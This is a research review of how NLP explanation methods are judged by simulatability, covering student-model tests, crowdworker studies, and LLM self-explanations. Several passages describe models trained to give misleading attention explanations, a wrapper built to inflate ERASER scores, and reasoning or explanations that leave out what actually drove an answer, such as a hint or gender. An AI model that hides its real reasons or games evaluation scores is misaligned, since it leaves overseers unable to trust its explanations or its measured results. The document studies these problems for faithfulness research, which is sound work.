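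*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022) followed up on a suggestion at the end of the earlier paper that explanations could be trained to raise the score. The method left the teacher unchanged and learned a weight for each of its attention heads, adjusting the weights according to how well a student then simulated the teacher. On IMDb with 1,000 examples, students scored 83.4 percent without explanations, 85.7 percent with attention averaged over all layers and 92.6 percent with the tuned weights. The tuned highlights also matched human markings better than those from any untuned method, although the tuning used no human markings.

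These students again learned through attention, so the study does not resolve the critic's objection. The results are also a reason for caution about the original ranking, because integrated gradients, the second-best method with BERT-base students in the lab's paper, lowered the score here to 81.8 percent. Fernandes and colleagues advise against judging explanations by this score alone, especially where the judgment could affect society.

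### How stable the rankings are

The lab measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The average τ across all combinations of student and learning procedure was 0.52, which means that about three in four pairs were in the same order, if there were no ties.

For BiLSTM students that differed only in settings such as size and learning rate, Pruthi and colleagues report an average of 0.95. The ranks they print agree less closely. Layer conductance, for example, ranks first with one group of settings and ties for fourth with another.

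Agreement with the two ERASER scores, an older pair of measures that rank LIME first, averaged 0.39 but varied widely. The ranking from the BiLSTM without attention agreed with one ERASER score at 0.76, but with the rankings from BERT students at only 0.28 to 0.42. Someone who used a single student could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on the student. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend averaging over varied students, learning procedures and amounts of data.

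The researchers also recommend testing explanations with the people who will use them. Their trial with 30 crowdworkers found no significant benefit from any method. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the human and automated results differed, and notes that the lab did not design the automated test to reproduce a human study.

The paper is also limited to comparing explanations of the same format. Comparing a written explanation with a list of highlighted words would require both to carry a similar amount of information. Hong and Roth (2026) later made such comparisons in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for language models that answer questions about a passage, but they did not equalize the information. They trained a small student model on each larger model's answers, with or without its explanations.

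Explanations that named the most influential sentences or words changed the student's exact-match score by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering added 15.3 points for a Llama model and 3.3 for a Mistral model. Hong and Roth also ran a test in which another language model read the explanation of one answer just before predicting the next. In that test, naming the most influential sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points, but the prompts they print do not include the passage, so the quoted sentence may have helped simply by supplying some of the passage's text.

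Giving explanations to a capable language model at prediction time raises another problem, because such simulators "can bypass explanations", as the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) puts it.

### Easy to falsify and good for teaching

*Learning to Deceive* showed that training can make attention weights misleading, yet *Evaluating Explanations* found attention the most effective of seven explanation methods. These results are compatible because the teacher model in *Evaluating Explanations* was trained normally, so nothing pushed its attention away from useful words.

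Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use this difference to criticize *Learning to Deceive*. They argue that changing the training objective produces a different model, so the experiment cannot measure how faithful attention is in the standard model. The argument is correct, but it does not help an auditor who cannot tell how a model was trained.

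Madsen and colleagues also tested ordinary models. They hid the words that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and checked whether it lost more accuracy than when they hid random words. They recomputed the rankings after each round, in case the model now relied on other words that carried the same information. On eight datasets, no method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on the model and the task. Attention's success as a teaching aid on film reviews may therefore not carry over to other problems.

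Nobody appears to have published a test of the student score on a model trained to hide what it relies on. The nearest experiment is Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with frozen weights, where adversarial attention guided another network poorly on film reviews but as well as ordinary attention on anemia records, with F1 scores of 0.932 and 0.931. The guided network also received the weights at test time, which the lab's protocol forbids.

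The lab's own deceptive models might be harder to detect than Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which often moved attention to an uninformative word. The lab's penalty leaves attention on words such as "medicine" that do help predict the label. A student that learned from those highlights could match the teacher on most biographies without learning the role of gender. Removing the gender words had lowered the accuracy of the lab's occupation classifiers by only two or three points, so the student's average agreement with the teacher over all biographies might barely drop. A better test would use biographies in which gender suggests one label and the rest of the text suggests the other.

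### Two meanings of simulatability

In section 4.2 of his essay, Lipton calls for a clear objective and evidence of achieving it. *Evaluating Explanations* provides both. The objective is to help a student predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, and the evidence is the gain over a student trained without explanations. A method can fail this test, as LIME did with the BERT-base student in the first column of the table. The objective suits someone who wants to anticipate a model's decisions, but it is less suited to a rejected loan applicant who wants grounds for an appeal, because being able to predict the model's decisions does not show whether the rejection was fair.

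The paper cites the essay as a source for measuring interpretability by "simulatability", but uses the word in a weaker sense. Lipton requires that a person be able to work through the model's whole calculation, while Pruthi and colleagues require only that the student's output match the teacher's. A BERT student that agrees with a BERT teacher on 95 percent of reviews does well by this standard, although no person could work through either model's calculation.

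The two meanings treat a model's parameters very differently. In Lipton's version, the person starts with the parameters. Pruthi and colleagues exclude them as a loophole, though they grant in a footnote that parameters would be a reasonable explanation for a linear model with few of them. Simulation accuracy also measures only whether the student's outputs match the teacher's, not how the student reached them. If a teacher labels a biography "physician" because of "Ms." and the student does so because of "practices medicine", the match still counts as a success.

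## Tests with people and the gaming of scores, 2021 to 2026

*Evaluating Explanations* also tested whether people, like the student models, could learn from highlighted words to predict the sentiment classifier's output. Thirty crowdworkers, divided into three groups, each read 60 film reviews. For 40 of the reviews, they also saw words highlighted by LIME, by attention or at random. They then had to guess the classifier's output for the other 20.

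The classifier was usually right, so workers could have scored well by judging the sentiment themselves. The researchers therefore chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A worker who always named the true sentiment would match its output only 50 percent of the time.

Workers averaged 68 percent after LIME, 69 percent after attention and 75 percent after random highlights. Individual scores varied so much that none of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people in each group, the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit. It also had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether highlighting helps. Every group beat 50 percent, but perhaps only because people misjudged the same reviews as the classifier.

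Pruthi and colleagues suspected that a few fixed examples give people too little information, and suggested letting them query the model with their own inputs.

### Editing reviews to change a prediction

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, again including Lipton, ran such a study in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) with 173 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The participants worked with models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60 percent accurate at this task, while a linear model reached 87.8 percent and BERT 89.8 percent, so participants were unlikely to confuse their own opinion with the model's.

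Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit it to lower the model's confidence or change its answer. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change what the review said about the stay.

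During training, some groups also saw highlighted words, which updated with each edit. Nobody saw highlights in the test reviews, which appeared after every second training review so that people would not forget what they had learned. People made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's response to about 225 different texts on average, far more than the crowdworkers saw in the earlier test.

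For BERT, the researchers compared LIME and integrated gradients with an explanation of the model as a whole. They collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear student model to reproduce BERT's outputs on them. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of the reviews. One group of participants saw highlights based on the student's word weights. Another also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most toward "genuine" and the 20 that counted most toward "fake".

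The table gives the averages for each group. A flipped review is one that a participant edited until the model changed its answer.

| Model | Explanation in training | Correct guesses (%) | Flipped in training (%) | Flipped in test (%) | Confidence drop in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
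| BERT | None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Linear student's word weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same, plus the word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved the accuracy of people's guesses, which stayed close to the 50 percent expected by chance. This is stronger evidence than the earlier null result because people could experiment with the model. The finding also holds for the linear model, a type many researchers had assumed was interpretable.

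The editing task showed differences between the explanations. The word list raised the share of flipped test reviews from 12.4 to 31.6 percent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. LIME and integrated gradients did not reliably help participants once the highlights were removed, although integrated gradients had helped during training.

The evidence is less certain for the linear model's own weights. In the test, people who had trained with them lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the control group did. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5 percent level in their text, but their table of effects marks it only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 6.0. Because that interval includes zero, the gain is unconfirmed. The linear student's weights without the word list raised test flips by an estimated 7.3 points, but that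 gain is also unconfirmed, with an interval from −0.8 to 15.4.

People in the LIME group paid attention to the highlights. The first time they replaced a word in a review, they chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67 percent of the time. LIME failed because changing those words affected the model's confidence less than changing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear student.

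The word list helped people edit reviews but not guess BERT's labels. Editing takes only a few words that push the model in a known direction, and a list of 40 is easy to remember, whereas guessing requires a person to weigh everything in a review at once. The list therefore gave people some control over BERT, but they couldn't learn from it why BERT had labeled a particular review as fake.

The results with people agree only partly with the lab's automated ranking. LIME did poorly in both. Integrated gradients ranked second with BERT-base students but didn't help people. The study with people did not include attention, which had ranked first. At the time, Arora and colleagues knew of no automated score shown to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality.

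### Inflating the ERASER scores

Researchers often use scores that need neither people nor students. The ERASER benchmark, a collection of datasets and measures released in 2019, has two of them. Both compare the model's confidence on a full text with its confidence on part of it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define them as follows:

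comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x without e)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | e) − f(ŷ | x)

Here x is the full text, e is the highlighted part, ŷ is the label the model predicts for x, and f is its confidence in that label. High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed. High sufficiency means those words alone are enough for a confident prediction. ERASER subtracts in the opposite order for sufficiency, but Hsia and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher is better for both.

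Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If its confidence fell to zero instead, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the highest possible value for this review.

A developer can produce that zero without improving anything. A review with its highlighted words cut out does not look like normal writing, and neither does a string of highlighted words. The lab trained a second BERT model to tell these fragments from whole reviews and built a wrapper around the original classifier:

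- If the input is a whole review, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns the usual output.
- If the input is only the highlighted words for a label, the wrapper reports full confidence in that label.
- If the input is a review without its highlighted words, the wrapper reports zero confidence in the label they supported.

On film reviews with attention highlights, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's predictions on whole reviews, so its F1 score stayed at 92.4. Sufficiency barely changed, from −0.11 to −0.09, partly because the classifier was already about 86 percent confident on highlighted words alone. Even for random highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper. On two of the other datasets, F1 fell slightly, by up to 1.5 points.

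*Learning to Deceive* changed a model's explanations while keeping its accuracy. Hsia and colleagues kept both and changed only the score. Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, so the result does not show that earlier comparisons on ordinary models were rigged. Hsia and colleagues argue instead that a benchmark should reward useful effort, as the race to lower error on the ImageNet image collection rewarded real advances in computer vision. If the easiest way to raise a score does nothing to improve explanations, the score cannot guide research. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

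The scores can mislead even when no one games them. When words are removed from a text, the model's confidence may fall because those words mattered, or because the model wasn't trained on such mangled text. LIME ranks first on both ERASER scores in *Evaluating Explanations*, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to LIME learning from altered texts much like those used for scoring. But in the hotel study, people who trained with LIME flipped the fewest test reviews of any BERT group.

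Another set of scores, EVAL-X, is supposed to detect label leakage. A separate evaluator model, trained on randomly masked texts and their correct labels, predicts the label from the highlighted words. If the highlights only encode the classifier's output, the evaluator should do badly.

Hsia and colleagues got around the test for codes by using real words. They took the classifier's output and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without looking at how the classifier had processed the text. With ten words highlighted per review, the evaluator was right 83.7 percent of the time, 8.8 points below the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5 percent. The method passed because the lab had set a drop of more than 10 points as the sign of a code. It would have failed with only one or five words highlighted.

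The paper did not test the lab's own student score. The wrapper should have no effect on it, because students see only whole reviews with their outputs and highlights, and the wrapper does not change those. The typical-word trick might raise the score, because a student could learn from such highlights which words go with which output and then predict better, even though the highlights show nothing about the teacher's inner workings. The word list that helped people manipulate BERT came from its outputs in much the same way. Such an explanation may be good for helping someone anticipate or influence a model, but it is poor for an auditor who needs to know what drove a particular decision.

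### Explanations tuned to the student score

Fernandes and colleagues tuned the weights on a teacher's attention heads to raise the student score, and the gain was largest for students with few training examples. With 500 film reviews, simulation accuracy rose from 81.7 percent without explanations to 91.5 percent with tuned ones. With 2,000, it rose from 84.8 to 92.8 percent, but untuned attention from the last layer reached 91.5 percent. Gains on images were smaller. With 4,500 training pictures, students scored 84.0 percent without explanations, 84.8 percent with averaged attention and 85.4 percent with tuned attention.

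The tuning did not produce obvious nonsense, but it only modestly improved the match with human markings. A word that people had marked scored above an unmarked one with probability 0.73, compared with 0.68 for attention averaged over all heads. Three volunteers who compared highlighted images also ranked the tuned version closest to how they would explain the decision themselves. The tuning may have avoided nonsense partly because it could only reweight 48 existing attention heads, which left little room to invent a code. An explainer that could highlight any words would be a harder test of the score.

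The volunteers judged how plausible the explanations were but did not try to predict the model's outputs, so the study does not show whether explanations that teach a neural network well also teach people.

### Written explanations from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and several recent studies judge these explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's behavior. The largest, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

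A model might first read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other language models then predict the first model's answer for a second patient who differs in at most two respects, once with the explanation and once without. As in the lab's framework, the correct diagnosis does not matter. Unlike the lab's students, the predictors can see the explanation when they predict, but it concerns a different patient, so it cannot just state the answer.

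The researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the normalized gain would be 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 percent. Explanations made the predictors more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible gain. Explanations helped most on diabetes and least on moral dilemmas.

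Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. A predictor apparently learns a lot from any sensible reason for an answer, whichever model wrote it, so most of the gain is not evidence of self-knowledge.

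Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. Its explanation gave a respectable reason but left out gender, just as the biography classifiers' explanations left out their use of pronouns. This pattern was not typical, however. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common.

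Researchers have begun to train language models on this kind of score too. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when their step-by-step reasoning let another model predict their answers to altered questions. In one version, they added a hint to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. If the hint changed the model's answer, the model's reasoning should include that fact. On a set of logic questions, a monitor reading the reasoning detected 12 percent of such cases before training and 87 percent after, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent.

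The training hardly helped with hints against an answer, and it improved prediction by only about 2 points on more general changes to the question. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from the answers rather than the reasoning, since a predictor that never saw the reasoning also improved. Fernandes and colleagues had avoided this ambiguity by leaving the teacher unchanged.

All these scores depend on language models as predictors, and these models can often do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the classifier had mislabeled half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the label names scored above 70 percent. They made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing any of its outputs, and explanations changed their predictions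 very little.

Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" created a new form of leakage, in which the best explanation merely revealed which real name belonged to which label. Withholding explanations at test time, the lab's main protection against leakage, did not prevent this, because a predictor could learn the names before the test. The study used fairly small predictors, with up to 15 billion parameters, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

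Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

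On a similar task, weak language models gained about 30 points and strong ones about 15. Part of the gain may have come from guessing more often, since the models could decline to answer. On the questions people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time.

Hong and Roth call the change in people's accuracy a modest improvement, but they report no significance test and acknowledge that the sample was small. The change is close to the null results the lab found with highlighted words. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people became surer of predictions that were barely more accurate. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a persuasive detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would label police work dangerous.
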